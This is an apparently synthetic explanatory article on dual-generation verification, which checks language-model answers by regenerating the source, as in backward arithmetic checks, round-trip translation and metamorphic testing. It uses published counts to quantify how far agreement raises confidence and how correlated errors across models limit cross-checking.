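# Dual-generation verification: checking a model's answer through a second generation

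## What dual-generation verification is

Dual-generation verification checks a language model's answer when no correct answer is available for comparison. The same model or a second one uses the answer to generate something new, such as a translation back into the original language or a number that was removed from the original problem. If the new text matches the original, the answer passes. The name is only descriptive, and researchers use half a dozen others for the same procedure.

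Software testers had trouble checking outputs long before language models existed. Testing a program requires an oracle, a way to tell whether the output for a given input is right. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) defines the oracle problem as having no oracle, or having one that requires too many resources to obtain and apply. Finding the shortest path through a network is a standard example. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) point out in *Metamorphic Testing* that anyone can confirm that a proposed path follows real links, but that in all but small networks there is no practical way to confirm that it is the shortest. A person who asks a model to translate a contract into a language they cannot read has the same problem.

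### The loop

The procedure starts from a source $x$, such as a question, a sentence, a program or a legal rule. A first generation $F$ turns the source into the first output, $y = F(x)$, which the procedure checks. A second generation $G$ works from the first output, with the source or the correct answer hidden, and produces new content $x' = G(y)$. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) expresses the ideal as $x \approx G(F(x))$, since some inverse $G$ should be able to recover the source's content if $F$ preserved it. Some versions also compute $y' = F(x')$ and compare $y'$ with $y$. The whole sequence, including the comparison, is called the loop. $F$ and $G$ can be one model under two prompts, two different models, or a model and an ordinary program. The prompt whose response enters the comparison is called the verifying prompt.

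*Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. Jackie has 10 apples and Adam has 8. How many more apples does Jackie have? Suppose the model has produced two candidate answers, 2 and 18. To check the first, it rewrites the answer as a statement (Jackie has 2 more apples than Adam), replaces the 10 in the question with X, and solves for X. It gets 10, which matches the original number. For 18, correct arithmetic gives X = 26, which doesn't match. Weng and colleagues repeat this check several times and keep the candidate that recovers the original number most often. In their illustration, the right answer recovers it four times and the wrong answer once.

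$G$ received Adam's 8 as well as the 2, because 2 alone could come from 10 and 8 or from 15 and 13. When $F$ discards information, $G$ also needs the rest of the source, and the check tests only the hidden part. That part must also affect the answer. Weng and colleagues mention a problem in which Dana works nine hours on Friday and some more at the weekend, but the question concerns only her weekend pay. $G$ cannot recover the nine from a correct answer to that question, so the check produces a false alarm, meaning that it fails even though the first output is correct.

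The opposite failure, in which a wrong answer passes, is worse. Suppose the model misreads "how many more" as "how many altogether" and computes 10 + 8 = 18. Working backward under the same misreading, it computes X = 18 − 8 = 10. This matches the hidden number, so the wrong answer passes. This is called a shared error because both generations contain the same mistake and therefore agree.

Two rates therefore describe any loop. The true agreement rate is the share of correct first outputs that pass, and the false agreement rate is the share of wrong ones that pass. Together, these rates determine how much a pass should raise confidence in an answer, and the next section calculates this for financial exam questions.

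Chen and colleagues describe the classical program checkers that the computer scientist Manuel Blum introduced. If such a checker rejects an output, the output is certainly wrong, but acceptance proves nothing. In a loop made of language models, even a rejected output may be correct, because $G$ makes mistakes of its own.

### How it differs from resampling and from asking

Two simpler checks also need no answer key. One is to ask the model the same question many times and see whether the answers agree. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the best-known version, which sampled up to 40 lines of reasoning per question, and accuracy rose with the number of samples. But every sample works from the same source in the same direction, so an error the model makes consistently will look like consensus.

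Such errors are common enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers that a model repeated with the same meaning in all 15 random samples. Across open models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of these errors stayed flat or rose slightly with size, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer. They also tested a detector that measures how much the sampled answers disagree. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of right from wrong answers, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones.

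A loop poses a different task in the second generation, so a mistake goes unnoticed only if it persists when the direction changes. This might expose some mistakes, but the misread apples show that it doesn't always. Using a different model for $G$ seems to offer better protection. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one.

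The other check that takes little compute is to show a model the question and the answer and ask whether the answer is correct. The model produces only a verdict. Tan and colleagues also tried this, and it scored 0.53 to 0.75 on the repeated errors, which is better than counting disagreements but still poor.

The most direct comparison between asking a model to check an answer and checking it through a second generation comes from work on formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do or a theorem asserts. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) had one model translate each specification into plain English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compare the translation with the requirement. In one example, the requirement is a program that removes the front element of an array. The specification has a wrong index, so the blind translation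 describes a program that removes the last element, which makes the fault obvious. They argue that the translator should be blind because a reader who already knows the requirement expects to find it in the specification.

Each method's score was the average of the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected. The loop beat a single direct question by 8.2 to 9.8 points across four formal languages. Part of that gain came from extra guidance in the prompt; against a direct question with the same guidance, the lead was 4.2 to 6.0 points. When the translating model could see the requirement, the share of faulty specifications caught was 6.0 to 8.8 points lower.

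With the strongest judge tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the loop lost its advantage over the guided direct question, and the two scored within a point of each other. However, that comparison used only a weaker version of the loop, in which the judge also sees the specification. The paper also cites an earlier study of model-written theorem statements in which the direct question did clearly better. So a second generation seems to help most when the judge is weak, and it doesn't always beat asking directly.

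### Comparing at the source or at the output

A source-side comparison checks the rebuilt source $x'$ against the original $x$, while an output-side comparison checks a later output $y'$ against the first output $y$. One comparison can accept a wrong answer that the other rejects.

For the earlier candidate answer of 18, working back correctly gives Jackie 26 apples. The original question gives her 10, so the source-side comparison correctly rejects the answer. An output-side comparison instead gives the model the rebuilt question as a new problem, which asks how many more apples Jackie has if she has 26 and Adam has 8. The correct reply is 18, which matches the first output, so the comparison passes an answer that is wrong for the original question. This happens because every later step followed correctly from the mistake, and the comparison leaves out the source, the only item in the loop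 that is correct by stipulation. An output-side comparison catches an error only if a later step departs from that error, for instance because the second generation silently corrects an implausible rule.

People use output-side comparison because outputs are often easier to compare. Software can decide whether two logical formulas are equivalent, but not whether two English paragraphs state the same law. Amster and colleagues describe a system that formalises a statute, translates it back into English, formalises it again, and compares the two formal versions. Comparing outputs also avoids flagging harmless differences. For example, a rebuilt question with 15 and 13 apples differs from the original, but its answer is still 2.

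Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, compare outputs in a different way. A model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right option, then solves the rewritten question. The test needs no outside answer key, but it measures whether the model is consistent, and a consistent model can still be wrong. Across ten models, the more consistent ones also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed mistakes.

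Source-side comparison has its own loophole, called leakage. If the first output copies the wording of the source, $G$ can rebuild the source even if none of the meaning was carried over. An and colleagues encountered this when they trained search agents, because an agent's queries tend to repeat the words of the user's question. They removed the agent's final response and replaced names in the queries with generic tags before asking for a reconstruction. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) test models by having them edit a document and then undo the edit. They warn of the extreme case, in which a model makes no edit and so returns a perfect document.

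### Ways to compare

Whichever side it works on, a loop needs a rule for what counts as a match. The usual ones run roughly from strict to loose:

- Exact match. The hidden 10 comes back or it does not. The same rule works for ordinary programs: Yu, Mang and colleagues (2023), in *Retromorphic Testing*, show a faulty factorisation program that splits 12 into 2, 2 and 2, and multiplying these gives 8.
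- Tests. If the source is a program, one can run the original and the rebuilt version on the same inputs. Agreement covers only the inputs tried.
- A solver, meaning software that decides whether two logical formulas can ever differ. This covers every case at once, but both sides have to be in a formal language.
- Embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and similar texts get similar lists. Someone has to choose a cut-off. Yu and colleagues use 0.6 for image captions, and one loop scored 0.129 after the captioning system took an airplane for a cylinder.
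- A judging model that receives both texts and decides whether they mean the same, as in the work of Amster and colleagues.

A looser rule accepts more right answers but also more wrong ones. Laban and colleagues found the general-purpose rules too coarse for their documents. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 is a serious error that barely alters the text, while changing it to 0.2 kilograms leaves the amount the same. They wrote a separate comparison program for each of 52 kinds of professional document. Generic similarity measures, and GPT 5.4 as a judge, accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in those programs' scores. This comparison treats the custom programs as the standard, but the butter example helps explain why the generic methods would score documents differently.

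### Ancestry and names

The oldest ancestor of dual-generation verification is back-translation, in which a text is translated into another language and back, then compared with the original. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, note that human translators have long checked their work this way. Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, used it to train translation models. One agent, which knows only language A, sends a sentence through a translation model to a second agent, which knows only language B. The second agent can judge whether the translation sounds natural but not whether it is accurate, because it can't see the original. It sends the sentence back through a second translation model, and both models learn from how closely the result matches the original. With a tenth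 of the usual bilingual text, the French-to-English system scored 27.50 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference translations, against 27.49 for a standard system trained on all of it. Zhu and colleagues applied the same idea to images, turning photographs into Monet-style paintings and back, and required the round trip to recover the original whether it started from a photograph or a painting. Metamorphic testing developed separately, in software engineering. Chen and colleagues proposed building new test cases from earlier inputs and outputs so that a known relation must hold between the results. For example, in a network without one-way links, swapping the start and end points should leave the shortest distance unchanged.

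Both training methods tested more than reconstruction. Xia and colleagues also rewarded natural-sounding sentences, and Zhu and colleagues also required the generated pictures to look like real members of the target collection. The extra tests matter because successful reconstruction shows only that $F$ and $G$ undo each other, and a secret code would pass that test as easily as a translation. Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Learning*, still described the theoretical understanding of the method as very limited, four years after it had begun to work in practice.

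The most similar method in software is retromorphic testing, by Yu and colleagues. It runs a forward program, then a backward program, and compares the result with the original input. In one example, they put a wrong constant in a program for the Fourier transform, which converts a signal into its frequencies. The faulty program passes a metamorphic test that adds 1 to the first input value and checks that every output value rises by 1. Running the forward and backward programs turns the input 1, 0, 1, 0 into 0.75, 0.68, 0.5, 0.32, which exposes the fault. A different metamorphic relation might also have caught it. The mismatch alone does not show which of the two programs is at fault, and the same problem arises with language models.

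The names differ by line of research. Researchers who work on programs call it round-trip correctness, and those who work on translation and images call it cycle consistency. For arithmetic, the usual terms are backward verification and backward reasoning. The latter comes from *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023), which hides each number in a question in turn and predicts it from a candidate answer. When a model judges its own output, the term is generator-validator consistency, or generator-evaluator self-consistency in Mancoridis and Hitzig's version. The last term can be confusing, because "self-consistency" alone nearly always means sampling many answers to the same question.

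## How much agreement is worth, measured on financial exam questions

Suppose a model answers a large batch of questions and gets a share $p$ of them right. This is its prior accuracy, the accuracy before anyone runs a check. If $t$ is the true agreement rate of the check and $f$ its false agreement rate, correct answers that pass make up $p \cdot t$ of the batch, and wrong answers that pass make up $(1-p) \cdot f$. Dividing the correct passes by all passes gives the chance that a passing answer is right:

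$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{p \cdot t}{p \cdot t + (1-p) \cdot f}$$

If 80 of 100 answers are correct, a check with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$ passes 72 of the correct answers and 6 of the 20 wrong ones, so 92% of the answers that pass are correct. If $f$ is also 0.9, 18 wrong answers pass with the 72 correct ones, and accuracy among the passes is 80%, the same as before the check. Whenever $t = f$, agreement is no evidence that an answer is correct, even if nearly every answer passes.

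The formula is simpler in odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{agree})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agree})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{t}{f}$$

A pass multiplies the prior odds that the answer is correct by $t/f$, which is called the positive likelihood ratio in medical testing. Since $t$ cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed $1/f$. A check that passes 60% of wrong answers can therefore improve the odds by a factor of 1.67 at most, even if it passes every correct answer. A strict check that passes only 5% of wrong answers improves the odds tenfold, even if it also rejects half of the correct ones. A fail multiplies the prior odds by $(1-t)/(1-f)$.

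### Rewriting 800 questions

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) published counts that can be used to calculate both rates. They drew 200 random questions from each of four sets of financial questions. Three sets are multiple-choice: Levels 1 and 2 of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam, and the Chartered Market Technician (CMT) exam, which covers the analysis of price charts and market structure. In the fourth, FinQA, the model must find figures in financial tables and calculate a number.

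One model rewrote each question in up to ten ways, with three versions of each, and another model screened the rewrites. Some rewrites reordered the answer options, relabelled them or reworded the wrong ones. Others paraphrased the question, translated it, negated it, swapped symmetric conditions, or added true context or irrelevant text. The tenth kind repeated the question with a different instruction on how to reason. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 then answered the originals and the rewrites. Each observation is one question under one kind of rewriting, with a consistency score from 0 (all answers different) to 1 (all the same). Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 0.8 or more as consistent.

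This check is closest to an output-side comparison rather than a full loop, because its new content comes from the question and not from the answer. A wrong first output cannot distort the rewritten question, which should help, but the model still works from question to answer every time, as it does in resampling. The values of $t$ and $f$ below apply to this kind of check, and a loop that works back from the answer could do better or worse.

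The 23,170 observations divide as follows:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 |

The column totals are 21,156 correct and 2,014 wrong, so $p = 21{,}156/23{,}170 = 0.913$. The true agreement rate is $t = 19{,}579/21{,}156 = 0.925$, and the false agreement rate is $f = 1{,}213/2{,}014 = 0.602$. Putting these into the formula gives

$$\frac{0.913 \times 0.925}{0.913 \times 0.925 + 0.087 \times 0.602} = 0.942$$

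Keeping only the consistent answers lowers the error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%, even though the ratio $t/f$ is only 1.54. The check passes 60% of wrong answers. To reach 99% accuracy with the same $t$, it would have to pass no more than about 10% of them.

More than half of the wrong answers pass the check. These consistent errors make up only 5.2% of all observations because most answers are right.

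On these numbers, the check is more useful for choosing which answers to review than for deciding which to trust. A person who reviewed only the inconsistent answers would read a tenth of the answers and find 40% of the errors. Two in three of the failed checks were false alarms, since 1,577 of the 2,378 inconsistent answers were correct.

The false agreement rate also varied a lot between question sets. It was 48% for CFA Level 1, 58% for Level 2, 60% for CMT and 83% for FinQA, although the models' overall error rate was between 8% and 9% on all four. On FinQA, even a check with no false alarms could lower errors only from about 9.0% to 7.6%. Calculated answers can repeat the same error despite the many possible wrong numbers, because a model that picks the wrong row of a table will keep computing the same wrong number. The comparison isn't quite even, because answer options can't be rewritten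 for questions that have none.

### Stable errors and stricter thresholds

Zhang and colleagues found that 77.7% of the consistent errors (942 of 1,213) repeated an identical wrong answer across all the rewrites. The share was 100% for reordered, relabelled and reworded options, 79% for translations and 69% for paraphrases. For irrelevant added text it was 0 of 67, an odd result that suggests a difference in record-keeping. About 1,170 wrong answers got a perfect consistency score, so the score apparently treats some differently written answers as the same, and the 77.7% may be an underestimate.

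Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 reduced consistent errors only from 7.2% to 5.05% of observations, and the rate changed little above 0.6. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the errors are not borderline cases.

But part of the flatness comes from how agreement is scored. The standard score for multiple-choice questions is $1 - H/\log n$, where $H$ is the entropy of the answers (a measure of how spread out they are) and $n$ is the number of answers. With one original and three rewrites, the score is 0.59 when three answers match and one differs, and the next possible score is 1. A threshold of 0.8 therefore already requires all four answers to match, which is the strictest rule possible without more rewrites. The result is still discouraging, since all four answers match and are wrong in 5.05% of all observations.

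The rewriting models don't seem to be the cause. Consistent errors made up 4.2% to 6.3% of observations across six combinations of tested model, rewriting model and screening model.

The main weakness is the sample. The 23,170 observations come from 800 questions, about 29 per question, and a model that misunderstands a question can answer it wrongly under every kind of rewriting. The effective sample is therefore much smaller than 23,170, and significance tests that treat each observation as independent overstate the certainty. All the questions also come from finance, so $t$ and $f$ are best read as measurements of these models on these exams.

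### The same calculation on harder questions

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) sampled 50 answers to each question without rewriting the question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Its overall accuracy was 48%. These figures give $t$ of about 0.83 and $f$ of about 0.71, so strong agreement raises the chance of a correct answer only from 48% to 52%.

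The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better on the same questions, with 52% accuracy. Its two generations agreed less often, but their agreement was stronger evidence that an answer was right. With $t$ at about 0.76 and $f$ at about 0.47, accuracy rises to 64% when the generations agree. Ding suggests that training after the initial stage may concentrate a model's answers on one option without making that option more likely to be right, but did not test this explanation. A minority of the questions also appear to be ambiguous or to have wrong answer keys, so some correct answers on which the generations agreed may have been marked wrong.

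Some of the agreement was unrelated to science. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content across the different orders on only 35% of them. When a multiple-choice question is repeated unchanged, a preference for certain option positions can produce consistent answers that look like knowledge, which is a reason to rewrite the question instead of only resampling it.

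### Claims that match wrong results

A check can have a very high pass rate and still give no information. In *SCIRIGOR*, Liu, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 100 analyses from scientific articles. Each agent received a question and the data, and had to write an analysis program, compute the results, draw a figure and state its findings. Liu and colleagues compared the results with an independent recomputation, and separately checked whether the agent's claims and figure matched its own results.

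Of 718 runs that executed successfully, 49.3% produced results unfaithful to the scientific target. The agents' claims matched their own results in 91.8% of the faithful runs and 91.0% of the unfaithful ones. This makes $t/f$ 1.01, so learning that a run's claims match its results raises the chance that the results are faithful only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

An agent can copy a number from its own results into a sentence equally well whether the number is right or wrong. Since the comparison never goes back to the data, it tests only the copying, not the calculation. Figures did a little better. They matched the results in 97.3% of faithful runs and 82.2% of unfaithful ones, so a match raises the chance of a right result to 55%. A mismatch is much more informative and lowers the chance to about 14%.

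Liu and colleagues describe a fault that a comparison can expose. A study of food-delivery work in extreme heat stores its estimate and two confidence limits on a logarithmic scale, and all three numbers need converting. An agent that converts only the estimate can still report the correct 18.0% increase and a correct-looking range, but its claim does not match its stored interval or the band in its figure, which are still on the wrong scale. If the agent had instead chosen the wrong data at the start, the claim, interval and figure could all have matched.

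The following table applies the same formula to all of these checks. The values for Ding come from rounded figures and are approximate.

| Source | What has to agree | Accuracy before | $t$ | $f$ | $t/f$ | Accuracy after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | GPT-4.1-mini's 50 samples | 52% | 0.76 | 0.47 | 1.64 | 64% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers to rewritten questions | 91.3% | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.54 | 94.2% |
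| Liu and colleagues | Figure and results | 50.7% | 0.97 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 55% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1's 50 samples | 48% | 0.83 | 0.71 | 1.17 | 52% |
| Liu and colleagues | Claims and results | 50.7% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 50.9% |

The true agreement rate is a poor basis for choosing a check. The check with the lowest $t$ has the best ratio because it also passes the fewest wrong answers.

### Whether a second model helps

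If a model keeps repeating its mistakes, using a different model for the check lowers $f$, but only if the two models make different mistakes. For a wrong first output to pass, the second model must also be wrong, and usually in the same way. If the second model fails on half of the questions that the first got wrong, and picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those failures, then $f = 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$.

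Software engineers relied on this remedy long ago. They had several teams write the same program separately, and some testers assumed that an output was correct whenever two versions agreed. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. The programs were very reliable individually, but two or more of them failed on 1,255 of a million test inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. Some of the shared faults arose because several programmers forgot that three points on a line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees.

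Language models show the same pattern. On 4,264 items that both of their models had answered, Zhang and colleagues found 159 shared consistent errors, 3.54 times the 44.92 expected if the models erred independently. The expected figure seems to cover shared errors of any kind. If so, it is fairer to compare it with all 282 items that both models got wrong, which gives a ratio of 6.3. Both ratios are less certain than they look because the data include repeated observations of the same questions.

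*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the question, measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer wrongly. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, against one third for random guessing among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, against 12.7% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

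A natural objection is that better models are wrong mainly on the hardest questions, so their errors overlap for an innocent reason. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at this. They measured similarity as

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. The correction is necessary because two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions by chance alone. Among 130 models, compared with others of similar accuracy from different developers, similarity still rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend.

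Shared errors also distort direct judging. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts mistakes it would also have made. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, graded against an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

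How much does it help to choose a checker from another family? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked this out for true-or-false claims, where there is only one way to be wrong. If two models accept shares $e_1$ and $e_2$ of the false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then

$$P(\text{both accept a false claim}) = e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

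If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, the share accepted by both would be 0.5% if their errors are independent and 5% if their errors overlap as much as possible. The second model would therefore miss between 5% and 50% of the first model's errors, so its error rate alone doesn't determine how good a check it is.

In their measurements on 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered joint acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading the models, joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. These figures come from simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations, so they may not hold exactly for written answers, but the explanation should. Roughly half of the joint errors came from the product $e_1 e_2$, which changing families does not reduce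 unless the new model is also more accurate.

This looks less hopeful than the low overlap Tan and colleagues found between a Llama and a Qwen model, but they counted a much narrower event, in which the second model also had to give the same wrong answer every time. The question format may also matter, since two models are more likely to pick the same wrong answer by chance when there are only two or three wrong options.

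Adding more models runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of $k$ correlated voters gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

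and even an unlimited number of similar judges could not exceed 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Differences in difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the panel's overall shortfall. The correct label in this test was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

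In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, so no vote among them could have produced a correct answer to those. The correlations between pairs of models predicted about seven such problems, so pairwise measurements can understate how often all the models fail together.

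Even so, correlated checkers can be useful. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Yet a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. The programs had already passed 200 tests against a reference version, so only rare errors remained.

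### Estimating the rates without an answer key

The formula needs values for $t$ and $f$, but estimating them normally requires an answer key, and the check is used because there isn't one. Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample in each new domain before trusting agreement there. The sample still has to be large enough to include several wrong answers, because only those help estimate $f$. At their error rate, 100 labelled answers would include about nine wrong ones, which would only narrow $f$ to between roughly 0.3 and 0.9. A collection of answers already known to be wrong would give a better estimate of $f$.

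Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure some of the shared errors between models without using labels. They ask two models to judge both a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both sentences, they share at least one error, whichever sentence is true. The rate of such cases is therefore a guaranteed minimum for the rate of shared errors. In their tests on written yes-or-no answers, adjusted for a tendency to answer yes, this method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. In most of the cases it missed, at least one model rejected the true sentence and accepted the false one. Those two answers are consistent with each other, so they can't be distinguished from correct answers without an answer key.

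## Translating a text into another language and back

Someone who reads only English cannot directly judge a model's translation of a letter into German, but they can have the model translate the German back and compare the two English texts. In this method, called round-trip translation, the letter is the source, the German is the first output, and the back-translation is the second generation. The user has to request the back-translation in a new conversation, because a model that can still see the original letter could repeat it.

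The method became popular with the free translation websites of the 1990s. *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) describes journalists and other lay users who relied on it, although specialists had warned against it since at least 1990. Their warnings concerned programs much weaker than today's language models, but the same problems can still occur.

### How a round trip can mislead

A system that copies the source gets a perfect score through leakage. Older systems copied single words. *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one system leaves "reclassified" and "Biotech" in English in a German sentence, and both words come back intact. A better system translates "Biotech" as "Biotechnologie", gets "Biotechnology" back, and loses points because the word has changed.

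A word-for-word mistranslation can also turn back into the original text. Somers gave the phrase "tit for tat" to Babelfish, a translation website, which produced "melharuco para o tat", a meaningless phrase in Portuguese. Babelfish then translated it back into "tit for tat". This is a shared error because both directions used the same wrong word-for-word match.

A good translation can also be translated back badly. "Select this link to look at our home page" became acceptable Italian, apart from a possible gender mistake, but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". Someone who saw only the English would have rejected the Italian.

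Words copied without being translated and errors that the back-translation reverses raise the false agreement rate, while errors made in translating back lower the true agreement rate. Somers adds that even two human translators would not reproduce the original word for word, so a strict comparison wrongly flags perfect translations.

### The dispute from 2005 to 2022

Somers accepted that nobody could judge a single sentence this way, but thought the errors might average out over a longer text. To test this, he needed two scores for each system. In the notation used earlier, with $M$ as a measure of similarity and $r_i$ as a human translation of sentence $x_i$, they are

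$$\text{forward} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M(F(x_i),\, r_i) \qquad \text{round-trip} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M(G(F(x_i)),\, x_i)$$

Only the forward score needs a human translation. If the round-trip score predicted it, people could do without one.

Somers ran four texts of about 100 sentences each through five free online translation systems. Measured with BLEU, forward and round-trip scores had almost no correlation (−0.04). With another word-overlap measure, the correlation was 0.61, which he still considered far too weak to be useful. On two of the texts, the system with the best forward score came fourth or fifth on the round trip. In a second experiment, the round trip made a children's story and a tourist phrase book look about as hard to translate as parliamentary speeches.

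Poor systems did well because they fell back on word-for-word translation, which is easy to reverse, when they couldn't analyse a sentence. One sentence came back beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us" and would still have scored 0.59 out of 1 on BLEU, since about two thirds of the original words had survived. Somers concluded that the method was good for "absolutely nothing". His one stated doubt was that both of his measures reward matching words whether or not the sentence makes sense.

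Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, responded to that doubt by comparing meanings instead of words. One of their sentences, "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly", came back as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately". Word overlap ranked this round trip 1,947th out of 1,997, and a comparison of embeddings ranked it 1,001st. They then scored 22 English–German systems that people had already rated. When Google Translate did the back-translation, word overlap correlated at 0.80 with the human ratings, and the two meaning-based measures correlated at 0.94 and 0.95.

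German was a favourable case. Across translations from English into eight languages, BERTScore, the better-known of the two measures, averaged 0.65, compared with 0.22 for word overlap, but BERTScore's result for Chinese was only 0.07. Moon and colleagues also noticed that a back-translator can repair a fault. If a system shortens "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim", a back-translator trained on enough news may restore the full name, which hides the omission.

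Zhuo and colleagues blamed copying for the earlier bad results. They built older, statistical translation systems and ran each twice, once copying unknown words into the output and once dropping them. With copying, forward and round-trip scores correlated at −0.90 to −1.00 on six language pairs. Without it, they correlated at 0.99 or 1.00. These figures rest on a handful of systems, however. The correlation between the systems' rankings on the two scores rose much less, to 0.20 for German into English, so one or two extreme systems probably account for much of the near-perfect fit.

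They also fitted a formula that predicts the forward score from two round trips, one starting in each language:

$$\text{forward}_{A \to B} \approx W_1 \cdot \text{RT}_{A \to B \to A} + W_2 \cdot \text{RT}_{B \to A \to B} + \beta$$

The formula's weights were set using one neural translation system, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 with the real BLEU scores, even for two systems that weren't used to set the weights. On news texts from a translation competition, however, round trips that started in the source language had an average correlation of only 0.58 with the forward score, compared with 0.86 for those that started in the target language. For English into Chinese, the correlation for round trips starting in the source language was 0.19. A person who has only their own English letter can run only this weaker kind, because they have no text in the target language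 to start from.

To detect copying, Zhuo and colleagues proposed passing each system's translations through every other system's back-translator and averaging the results. When they added two copying systems to groups of three to five that did not copy, this method always identified the pair, while checking each system with its own back-translator never did.

### Frontier models in 2026

Researchers have revived the method for a different purpose, comparing language models with each other. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue that the usual multilingual tests measure mathematics and general knowledge more than language. Their alternative, Lost in Translation, consists of 200 English texts. A fifth are academic abstracts, a fifth are informal writing full of slang, and translating the rest depends on things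 like politeness, implication and keeping track of who is who.

Each text passes through a chain of four languages before it returns to English. The eight chains cover 31 languages. One runs through Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and another through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. Skorobogat and colleagues tested 22 configurations of models from 2025 and early 2026, nearly all of them open-weight. They counted a model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two configurations.

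A judging model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared the two English texts and listed the errors. Each text is scored out of 100 and loses 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. It needs at least 80 points to pass, so it can pass with four major errors but not with one critical error. Rankings barely changed when the judge gave a single overall score instead.

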